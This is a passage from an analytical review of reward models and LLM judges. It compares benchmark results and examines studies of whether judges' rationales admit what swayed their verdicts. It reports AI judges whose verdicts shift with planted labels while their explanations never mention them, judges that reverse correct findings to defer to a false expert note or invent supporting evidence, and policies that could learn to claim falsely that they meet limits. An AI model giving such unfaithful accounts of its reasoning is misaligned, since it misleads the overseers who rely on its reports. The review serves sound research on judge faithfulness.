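| Wang and colleagues, GRAM | Familiar pairs | 69.3 | 66.8 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, GRAM | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | – |
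| Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 | RewardBench | – | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 | RM-Bench | – | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 | RMB | – | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, GRAM-R² | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, GRAM-R² | JudgeBench | 74.4 | 76.9 | 81.0 |

The JudgeBench results warrant some caution. The scalar model in this experiment, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 88% on the knowledge questions, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 59%. The scalar model is unlikely to know that much more, so its training data may resemble the test pairs. GRAM-R²'s lead over the verdict-only model also comes almost entirely from reasoning, one of the four domains, and the domains average fewer than 90 pairs each.

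### Strong scalar models and a lighter design

Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters, nevertheless came first in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 ranking, with a score of 84.1%. The best generative judge, LMUnit, has 72 billion parameters and scored 82.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. Gemini did much better than Skywork in mathematics, by 89.8% to 77.6%, but much worse on focus, safety and factual accuracy. The ranking dates from 2025, so it leaves out the stronger general models released since. It also compares a specialised reward model with general models such as Gemini that had no special training as judges, although Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative model and kept the better result.

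RM-R1's overall lead over scalar models depends on one benchmark, RM-Bench. Its best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, against 78.8% for the best scalar model in the comparison. RM-R1 was 13 points better on RM-Bench, but the scalar model was ahead by 4.2 points on RewardBench and by 0.7 on RMB. Among small models, an earlier Skywork scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.5%, while the better of two RM-R1 versions with 7 billion parameters averaged 73.9%.

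In *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for a different design. Their system, ESFP-RM, judges answers with a masked language model, an older and usually much smaller kind of model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. A separate language model first writes two explanations of the answer, one assuming it is correct and one assuming it is not. The masked model reads each explanation and fills in "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer is correct. The reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes".

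On RMB and SHP, another preference dataset, the best version of ESFP-RM averaged 61.1%. The best generative model with explanations averaged 58.0% and the best scalar model 58.7%, so the generative design brought no advantage here. But the models compared with ESFP-RM were weak. None was a trained reasoning reward model, and no model scored above 54% on SHP. ESFP-RM scored 61.4% and 69.1% on the two halves of RMB, whereas Chen and colleagues report 69.3% on RMB for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 73.0% for their own. The two papers may have run the benchmark differently, but the gap is large enough to doubt that ESFP-RM would beat the best generative or scalar models.

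### Where the advantage comes from

The sources of GRAM-R²'s improvement can be roughly separated because Wang and colleagues also trained a version on the extra unlabelled data without written reasons. That version scored 80.4% on RM-Bench. The full system scored 9.7 points higher than the scalar model. About 3.2 of those points came from switching to a generative verdict, 1.2 from the extra data and 5.3 from training with reasons and writing them. The full system beat the ordinary verdict-only model by 7 to 9 points in mathematics, code and safety, but by only 1.2 in chat.

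Some of those 5.3 points might come from a stronger model's knowledge, since a model with 14 billion parameters wrote the reasons that the 8-billion-parameter model learned from. RM-R1's worked examples also came from stronger models, which raises the same doubt. However, Chen and colleagues trained another model on the same examples and then taught it to give only verdicts. It averaged 77.8%, compared with 77.4% for a model that had never seen the examples and 81.2% for RM-R1. Learning from a stronger model's reasons thus seems to help little unless the reward model then writes its own.

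Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 samples, and this extra computation explains part of the advantage in their results. For the model trained on UltraFeedback, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. A single rationale would therefore have given about 78.1%, slightly less than the 78.9% of the model that wrote no reasons. Voting cannot explain the much larger lead of 16 points on reasoning items after training on UltraInteract, since it added only about 5 points there. For GRAM-R², a vote over 16 samples added just 0.4 points on RM-Bench. However, none of these experiments gave a scalar model as much computation as a written rationale takes, for example by averaging the scores of many scalar models.

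Better data can matter more than any of this. Skywork's first scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1% on RewardBench 2, and its scalar successor on the same base model scored 84.1%. The main change was a larger effort to collect and check preference data. The base model matters too, particularly in mathematics, where Malik and colleagues found that scalar models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times the size. A difference in accuracy between RM-R1, which uses Qwen, and a scalar model built on Llama could therefore come from the base models as much as from RM-R1's reasoning.

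### What accuracy says about the two claims

These results suggest that generative reward models are more adaptable in one sense, since they usually do better than scalar ones on unfamiliar tasks when both start from the same model and data. Written reasons help most where an answer can be checked step by step, but GRAM shows that some of the advantage doesn't depend on them. GRAM also adapted to a new task with little labelled data. After further training on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. This is useful to developers, but it still requires retraining, which advocates of written criteria hope to avoid.

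Accuracy is not direct evidence of transparency, as ESFP-RM shows. Explanations raised the average accuracy of its best version from 54.5% to 61.1%, even though one of the two explanations for every answer argued for a false conclusion. Ning and colleagues also tried explanations from models of very different sizes and found that, beyond a modest level of quality, better explanations hardly improved the verdicts.

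## Whether explanations admit what moved the verdict

A judge's accuracy does not show whether its stated reasons are faithful, and those reasons are usually hard to check because nobody knows what caused the verdict. Researchers can test them by introducing a possible cause, such as a label attached to an answer. If the label changes the verdict, a faithful rationale should mention it.

### Planting a known cause

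Researchers first used this method on written reasoning in general. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models began to favour that position, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that they wrote detailed justifications even when this preference led them to a wrong answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested judges with planted cues. A judge compares two answers, then compares them again after reading that a certain percentage of people prefer one of them or seeing an invented citation.

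Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, also checked whether the judge's rationale mentioned the cue. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair they added a sentence about each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and a matching one dating Response 2 to 1950. They then swapped the two labels, changing nothing else, and asked for a new verdict.

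The experiment measures how much the verdicts depend on the labels (the verdict shift rate) and the percentage of rationales that mention the labels (the cue acknowledgement rate). If the verdict shift rate is high and the cue acknowledgement rate is near zero, the rationales omit something that affected the verdicts.

This works even if the labels are informative. A 2025 explanation of a medical question may well be more reliable than one from 1950, and a judge could sensibly take the date into account, but its rationale should then mention it.

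### GPT-4o and the date labels

When the first explanation in each pair was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 42. Its rationales cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a date.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift in two ways, which can give different results. Their methods section defines it as the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables report the difference between the two selection rates, 72% − 42%. In that difference, changes that follow the newer label are offset by changes that follow the older one. The result would be 30 points if 30 of every 100 verdicts changed and all followed the newer label, or if 58 followed the newer label and 28 followed the older one. The published rates are therefore compatible with anything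 from 30 to 86 changed verdicts per 100.

The sampling error also depends on the unknown number of changed verdicts. With 30 changed verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift is about 21 to 39 points, and with 86 it is about 13 to 47. Either way the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. The other judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shifted by 16 points on the explanations but by only 4 on the stories, which could be chance. The absence of any acknowledgement is a firmer result. Even if the two rationales for each pair count as one observation, a true acknowledgement rate above 3% would be unlikely to produce no acknowledgements in 100 observations.

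### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Despite the paper's title, some judges' rationales did mention the labels. On the factual explanations, the date labels shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts by 32 points, about as much as GPT-4o's, but 57% of its rationales mentioned the dates. The verdicts of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B both shifted by 37 points; 46% of Gemma's rationales mentioned the dates, and none of Llama's did.

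With short stories, the mentions nearly disappeared while many of the shifts remained large:

| Judge | Shift from date labels (points) | Rationales mentioning dates | Shift from education labels (points) | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
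| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its rationales when judging explanations but in only 13% when judging stories, even though swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved its verdicts on stories by 74 points. A developer who had tested the judge only on factual questions would have greatly overestimated how often its rationales for fiction disclose this influence.

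The gender labels produced net shifts of at most 6 points, and no rationale mentioned them. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender, but their measure shows only that the judges had no consistent preference. If ten verdicts moved towards the man's text and ten towards the woman's, the net shift would be zero.

The ethnicity labels show the opposite problem. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its rationales for explanations, though its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. A judge may mention a label to set it aside, or just to identify which text it is discussing. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) therefore separates rationales that rely on the cue from those that mention but discard it and those that never mention it. It counts a rationale as faithful only if the rationale relies on the cue and the cue changed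 the answer.

The acknowledgement rates for the six judges cover all the rationales, including those for verdicts that the labels did not affect. Qwen3-235B's 57% therefore does not show how often it mentioned the labels when they had changed its verdict. Of its 200 rationales for explanations with date labels, about 114 mentioned the dates. If the labels changed 32 verdicts, 64 of the 200 rationales belong to the affected pairs, and anywhere from none to all of those 64 could be among the 114. A rate of zero has no such ambiguity, so the findings about GPT-4o and the other judges that never mentioned the labels are more secure.

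### What the prompts asked for

Both experiments used the same prompt, which tells the judge to consider "correctness and clarity" and to return two fields, the chosen response and then a brief reason. The experiments therefore test explanations written after the verdict, but most generative reward models write their reasons first. Asking for a brief reason about quality also gives the judge little encouragement to mention a date, even if the date affected its choice.

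The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested are also general language models prompted to judge, rather than reward models trained on preferences, and all of them are old by the end of 2026. However, newer judges do not seem to be much less influenced by cues. In the twelve cue tests reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the cues changed an average of 8.7 of every 100 verdicts by GPT-4o and 9.7 by the median judge from 2026, after subtracting the changes expected by chance. These tests measured only verdicts, so they do not show whether newer judges' explanations acknowledge the cues more often.

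### Recording evidence before the verdict

If explanations written after the verdict are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to have the judge set out its evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 comparisons of summaries. In most of their tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither was better. But the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarisation method.

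Each judge worked in three ways. In the direct version, it gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria version, the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria to consider. In the evidence-first version, it wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, scored the summaries using only those notes, and then gave a verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges false labels, recorded their verdicts, and then revealed the correct labels. The direct judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts and the criteria judges 76% to 82%, but the evidence-first judges changed only 5% to 22%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 comparisons per judge, sampling error would be under 3 points either way, too small to explain the gap.

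Ties may explain much of it. Without labels, the evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while the direct judges never did, although their prompt allowed it. A judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few preferences to revise. With false labels, for example, the evidence-first version of Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in 83 of 1,000 pairs and later revised about 50 verdicts. If all 50 were among those 83, it would have revised about 60% of the preferences it had expressed, but only 5% of its verdicts overall.

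However, "tie" was usually the right answer. Two people who each checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The evidence-first judges also kept to their ties when labels were added. The criteria judges called 71% to 84% of pairs a tie without labels, but only 8% to 22% with correct labels, and most of the new verdicts favoured the summary labelled as a language model's. So recording evidence helped these small models ignore a label when neither text was better. The experiment does not show whether it would help when one answer is better and the label favours the other, which is a more important case for a reward model that usually has to choose.

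Naming criteria in the prompt made some biases worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved towards it by 4 to 11 points for the direct judges, 9 to 14 for the criteria judges, and no more than 2 for the evidence-first judges. A more confident tone had a similar effect. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency let a judge justify rewarding an assertive style. Their paper describes the criteria judges as writing notes and scores before deciding, but the prompt printed in it puts the verdict first and a short explanation afterwards, as in the direct version. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before a verdict.

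The study's evidence on the rationales is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations written with and without labels for pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite in direction. Unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, so it is hard to believe that two explanations of the same verdict were further apart than that. The paper is also inconsistent about how false labels affect direct judges. When discussing the raw counts, Tapwal and colleagues describe these judges as favouring the side the label indicated, but their main measure of this shift is about zero.

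### Judges that investigate before deciding

Stronger judges, which can gather their own evidence, can also be swayed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as judges of other AI systems' work on tasks such as repairing code and reorganising files. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect the results. Each judge assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and had the judge assess the item three more times.

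The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 18% of its correct verdicts overall. When Brown and colleagues told it to cite a specific piece of evidence for each requirement, the loss fell only to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced it to 5%, but whoever writes such a warning has to know which kind of cue to expect. The small effect of citing evidence does not directly contradict the result from *Faithful or Fabricated?*, because the instruction was a checklist in a single prompt, without separate stages that fixed the evidence before any scoring. It suggests, though, that asking for evidence is not enough by itself.

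The written record revealed more here than in the experiments with date labels. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly, then failed the work in deference to the expert. A panel of language models classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's overturned verdicts and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as reversals of this kind, in which the judge investigated as usual, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then reversed it to agree with the note. A reader who compared the findings with the verdict could notice the mismatch. In other cases, which were more common among the two open-weight judges, the judge invented evidence for the expert's view or stopped looking too early. A reader would find those rationales harder to fault because the reasons agree with the verdict.

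Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a similar gap between evidence and verdict without planting a cue. The judges were checking factual claims and could answer that the evidence was conflicting. On 150 claims with that label in the dataset, four recent models chose one side in 21% to 48% of cases, although the prompt explained the "conflicting" option in detail and gave three examples. Xu then asked two of the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. They recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had chosen one side. Having a judge first separate the evidence for and against the claim reduced the problem but did not remove it.

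### What is known about trained reward models

None of these experiments measured whether explanations from a trained reasoning reward model, such as RM-R1 or DeepSeek-GRM, mention what influenced the verdict, and no published test seems to have done so. The available evidence covers either the verdicts of trained reward models or whether reasoning models' explanations mention such influences on other tasks.

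Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether planted cues change a judge's verdicts. They took pairs of answers with known human preferences and planted twelve kinds of cue, mostly by rewriting the texts. For example, they added an invented reference to the worse answer and removed references from the better one. With the cues, 10% to 12% of previously correct verdicts became wrong for three prompted reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini), and 24% to 42% for four generative models trained as judges. The rate was 11% for two recent Skywork scalar reward models, although only nine of the twelve cues apply to scalar models.

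These rates count changes in one direction only. The same rewriting turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 points. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 5 points, the better Skywork model 1.5, and the four trained generative judges between 11 and 21. The trained judges are smaller and mostly older than the prompted reasoning models, so training may not be the reason they lost more. Still, the Skywork result shows that a reward model can resist many planted cues without writing any reasons, and the trained judges were easily swayed even though they wrote evaluations.

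Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning with making judges more robust. Their results give limited support for this, because Kimi K2, a prompted model that does not reason at length first, had a rate of 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini's 12.3%. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests four models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on or off, the models relied on sources with impossible statistics about as much as on sources with valid ones.

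Reasoning may improve candour more than robustness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for models without reasoning training. If this carried over to reward models, RM-R1 would acknowledge the influence of the date labels much more often than GPT-4o did. *The Silent Judge* reports a less encouraging result from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues put the answer to a question into the prompt as a hint. The reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

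The type of cue probably accounts for some of the disagreement. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports on eleven models given hints that they had to decode, for instance by doing arithmetic. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. A date label needs no decoding, so a model can use it without writing anything down.

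A more serious problem for reward models is that reasoning models may be no more open than ordinary ones about biases they picked up in training. The comparison in *Biases in the Blind Spot* of two models built on the same base, only one of them trained to reason, suggests this. A learned preference for a certain kind of answer is harder for a model to mention than a remark about a professor, which is a separate piece of text it can refer to. When a reward model scores answers during a policy's training, they do not normally carry dates or authors' names, and developers worry instead about features of the answers themselves, such as length, formatting and tone. The 59% therefore probably overestimates how often a reward model would admit that it preferred an answer for its length.

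Outcome supervision, the usual way to train reasoning reward models, is another reason for caution. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers can raise a model's accuracy without making its answers depend more on its written reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) compares models from the same family and finds that training on worked examples tends to preserve faithfulness, while adding standard reinforcement learning can reduce it. Neither paper studies reward models, but RM-R1 was trained in the same two stages, in that order. The problem may be fixable, since models in the first paper came to depend more on their written reasoning after training on a small set of expert examples, or when the reward also measured how much the reasoning affected the answer.

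## Whether the model's reasons match human reasons

Tests with planted cues can reveal that a rationale omits a cause of the model's judgment, but not whether the stated reasons are good. Other researchers therefore compare a model's reasons with those of people who judged the same answers. They also study models trained to reason about rewards, such as RM-R1, which the cue experiments did not include.

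### Counting the human reasons a model recovers

Wang and colleagues, who compared o3 and o3-mini on the adverts for Tips, call their measure rationale consistency. They built a test from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts choose between two answers and explain why. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into short, separate points and dropped duplicates, contradictions and vague remarks. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points (4.4 on average).

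The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model matches these reasons to the human points, using each reason and each point at most once, so a single broad reason cannot count several times. A match earns 1 if the reason fully makes the human point and less if it makes only part of it. A point that the model misses or contradicts earns 0. For each comparison,

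rationale consistency = total score of the best matching / number of human points

and the model's overall result is the average over all comparisons.

In the Tips example, o3 scored 3/4 = 0.75 and o3-mini scored 0. One of o3's reasons was that at least two of answer A's adverts were 110 to 120 characters long, over the limit of 100. This is correct, since two have 119 and 120 characters. The o3-mini model favoured answer B partly because its heading announced adverts "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained on such a judge could learn to label its answers as within a limit even when they exceed it.

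Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.36, GPT-4o 0.25 and o3-mini 0.21. Although o3-mini and o3 agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower. All 19 models date from before 2026, so the best current models may well do better.

A score of 0.4 is better than it looks, because even a perfect judge could not always reach 1. A judge that gives five reasons can cover at most five of seven human points, or 71%. The human list also pools the comments of several experts, who may each have noticed different things. In one comparison, a user insists that a minister admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The pooled list has three points against the worse answer, but the third expert made only one of them and so would have scored 0.33. The average score of individual experts would be a fairer standard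 than 1, but the paper doesn't report it.

The matching can also be too generous. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that updates old Python code, from adding certain imports. One of the human reasons is that answer A's method would disable all imports, not just the unwanted ones. A trained model received credit for this reason after writing that A "fails to mention possible need to manually adjust imports", which is a different objection.

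The rankings seem fairly stable. Scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching in place of a weaker Qwen model, although both could be counting too many matches in the same way. Wang and colleagues also collected 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators. The rankings of nine models on these comparisons and on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.85.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. These experiments provide no evidence that o3-mini or any other judge did this.

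### How outcome supervision changed the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with GRPO in two ways. One version earned reward only for the right verdict. The other also had to give reasons that matched the human points. Both learned to predict the human verdicts about equally well during training, but their reasons diverged:

| | Before training | Outcome supervision | With rationale supervision |
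|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style alone | 4% | 26% | 3% |

One prompt was a request for a list of moves for a video-game fighter. The experts objected that answer B got the name of the setting wrong, was inconsistently formatted and left out a section. Before training, the model found one of these faults. After outcome supervision it found none, and instead praised answer A for its organised sections and consistent spelling. With rationale supervision it found all three.

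Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort it takes to find exactly where an answer goes wrong, since a model that skips this step can still often choose correctly between two answers. They also suggest that one-sided praise shows that the model picked the winner first and justified the choice afterwards. That is plausible, but they infer it from the wording of the reasons and did not test when or how the model reached its verdict.

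One-sided praise nearly disappeared under rationale supervision, but this is less impressive because the human lists contain hardly any praise. GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems, so a model rewarded for matching the lists learns to list faults. The lists can't explain the rise from 18% to 62% under outcome supervision, which didn't use them.

### A reward for reasons

The rationale reward is average precision, a measure that researchers developed to evaluate search engines. It is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list:

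average precision = sum of the precision at each matching reason / number of human points

The precision at a given position is the share of the model's reasons up to and including that position that match a human one. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the first, second and fourth of the model's five reasons match. The precision at these positions is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. These add up to 2.75, and dividing by the experts' four reasons gives an average precision of 0.69. If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the sum would be 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 = 1.43 and the average precision would be 0.36. Rationale consistency would be 0.75 in both cases, but training would favour the first list.

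Wang and colleagues multiply this number by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore earns a reward only if its verdict is right and at least one of its reasons matches. But the formula does not penalise extra reasons at the end of the list, and Wang and colleagues did not limit the list's length during training, so a model could gain by adding speculative objections in case one of them matches.

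Rationale supervision raised consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, which the training data did not cover. Outcome supervision lowered consistency on creative writing by 7 points, so the rationale reward mainly helped on unfamiliar material by preventing a decline.

Verdicts also became more accurate. The larger reward model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, up from 84.9% with outcome supervision, and 82.0% on JudgeBench, up from 75.7%. The gains were slightly larger for a model with 14 billion parameters.

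Wang and colleagues then used each of the two larger reward models to train a policy from the same starting point. They evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-supervised reward model and 69.1% after training with the other. The confidence intervals for the last two scores, 60.3–63.6% and 67.5–71.0%, do not overlap. On hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain requirements, such as word limits, that a policy can ignore when a careless judge fails to check them.

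### Spurious correctness and worse policies

Lai and colleagues use a simpler measure in *R-Align*. They call a verdict spuriously correct if it is right but its rationale misses the main reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The better answer offers sympathy and advice, while the other explains the amygdala. The judge picks the better answer but gives its use of bullet points as the reason.

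To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for every pair. For HelpSteer3 it merged the human experts' comments. For two other benchmarks, which have only labels, it was told the right verdict and wrote the reasons itself. Gemini 3 Pro then extracted the decisive points from each reference judgment and checked whether the reward model's rationale contained them. On HelpSteer3 the results were as follows:

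| Model | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| RM-R1, built on DeepSeek-R1's distilled Qwen | 73.2% | 50.7% |
| RM-R1, built on Qwen | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome supervision | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, rationale supervision | 76.3% | 29.2% |

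RRM-32B, the largest model from *Reward Reasoning Model*, was at least as accurate as the much smaller Qwen3-14B, but its reasons were considerably worse.

GPT-5 looks much better here than on rationale consistency, where it recovered only 36% of the human points. Much of the difference is probably because Lai and colleagues require only the decisive points, while Wang and colleagues count every point. The choice of reference also matters. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of spurious correctness, 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and did the marking. On the two benchmarks without human comments, the test measures agreement with Gemini's reasons, which may differ from human ones.

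Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Rewards rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Since the two reward models had almost the same accuracy, Lai and colleagues conclude that a reward model's benchmark accuracy does not predict how well the policy trained with it will perform.

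Across seven reward models, the reported correlation with the quality of the resulting policy was only 0.37 for accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 for the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six models, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. On the two other benchmarks, the same six models give 0.65 and 0.66 for accuracy, and 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still correlates more strongly with policy quality than accuracy does, but six models are too few to establish the difference.

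The training experiment is better evidence because it changes only the reward. Lai and colleagues trained reward models by giving them 1 point if both the verdict and the reasons were right, and 0 otherwise. Policies trained with these models scored about 2 points higher, on average across eight benchmarks, than those trained with outcome-supervised models. Outcome supervision itself had little effect. It lowered the policy's average by 0.5 points for the smaller reward model and raised it by 0.3 for the larger, compared with an untrained Qwen judge.

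The gains were uneven. With the smaller reward model, rationale supervision raised the policy's score on WildBench, a collection of real user requests, from 84.3% to 89.2%. But it lowered the score on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, from 30.3% to 26.9%, below the 32.0% the policy scored before any of this training. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons for the training data, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from rewarding reasons.

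### Making a few human critiques go further

Human reasons are expensive to collect, and most preference datasets contain only labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* proposes RM-NLHF, a method that uses the pairs with human critiques to learn how to score critiques on the rest. When the reward model gives the right verdict, it earns 1 point plus a bonus for a critique that resembles the human one. A second model, MetaRM, learns to predict this total from the prompt, the two answers and the critique, so it can estimate the bonus for pairs without a human critique. But MetaRM outputs only a number, so developers cannot see why it prefers one critique to another.

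Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail. Their training data consist of 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. One component learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another marks each key point as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. The score is

2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

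With three points matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the reward model had left out the misstated point, the score would be 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, only critiques with the right verdict earn this bonus.

The key points also help with pairs for which every critique in the group reaches the wrong verdict. GRPO then has no correct critique to compare with the wrong ones. The reward model receives the key points and the marks for one failed critique, but not the right verdict, and tries again. If the new critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one.

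A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks with EnGRICH and 67.4% with outcome supervision. Li and colleagues also tried the two earlier methods, and neither clearly beat outcome supervision. With the Gemma model, RM-NLHF averaged 67.2% and the method of Wang and colleagues averaged 66.6%. With a smaller Qwen model, outcome supervision and both earlier methods averaged about 66%, compared with 69.2% for EnGRICH.

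This is the best evidence against a general benefit from rationale supervision, though it comes from a group promoting a rival method. The comparison was also unequal, because Wang and colleagues' method needs human reasons, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them. It still nearly matched outcome supervision on 60,000 pairs, which could count in its favour.

It is also unclear how much of EnGRICH's gain comes from human reasons. For pairs without human critiques, the component that lists key points earns reward when its points rank critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. The points are therefore useful for predicting labels but may not be the ones a person would make. Without this further training, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below outcome supervision. When Li and colleagues used the key points only for pairs with human critiques, the average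 was 67.4%, the same as with outcome supervision. But results improved as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, so the critiques contribute something.

EnGRICH also brought the model's reasons closer to human ones. Li and colleagues found that 17% of the full system's right verdicts came with a critique that disagreed with the human critique's main argument, compared with 26% without the reward for key points.

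The effects on policies across the three studies are as follows:

| Study and test | Policy before training | Trained with outcome-supervised reward model | Trained with rationale-supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, eight benchmarks, smaller reward model | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
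| Lai and colleagues, eight benchmarks, larger reward model | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Li and colleagues, creative writing, EnGRICH | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Li and colleagues, creative writing, RM-NLHF | 15.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Li and colleagues, creative writing, method of Wang and colleagues | 15.2 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

In each study, the developers' own method produced the best policy. Wang and colleagues found a seven-point advantage in creative writing, but it did not reappear when Li and colleagues tried the method with a smaller policy and fewer pairs. An independent replication that used the same data for every method would be more convincing than any of these results.

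### Why a match is not faithfulness

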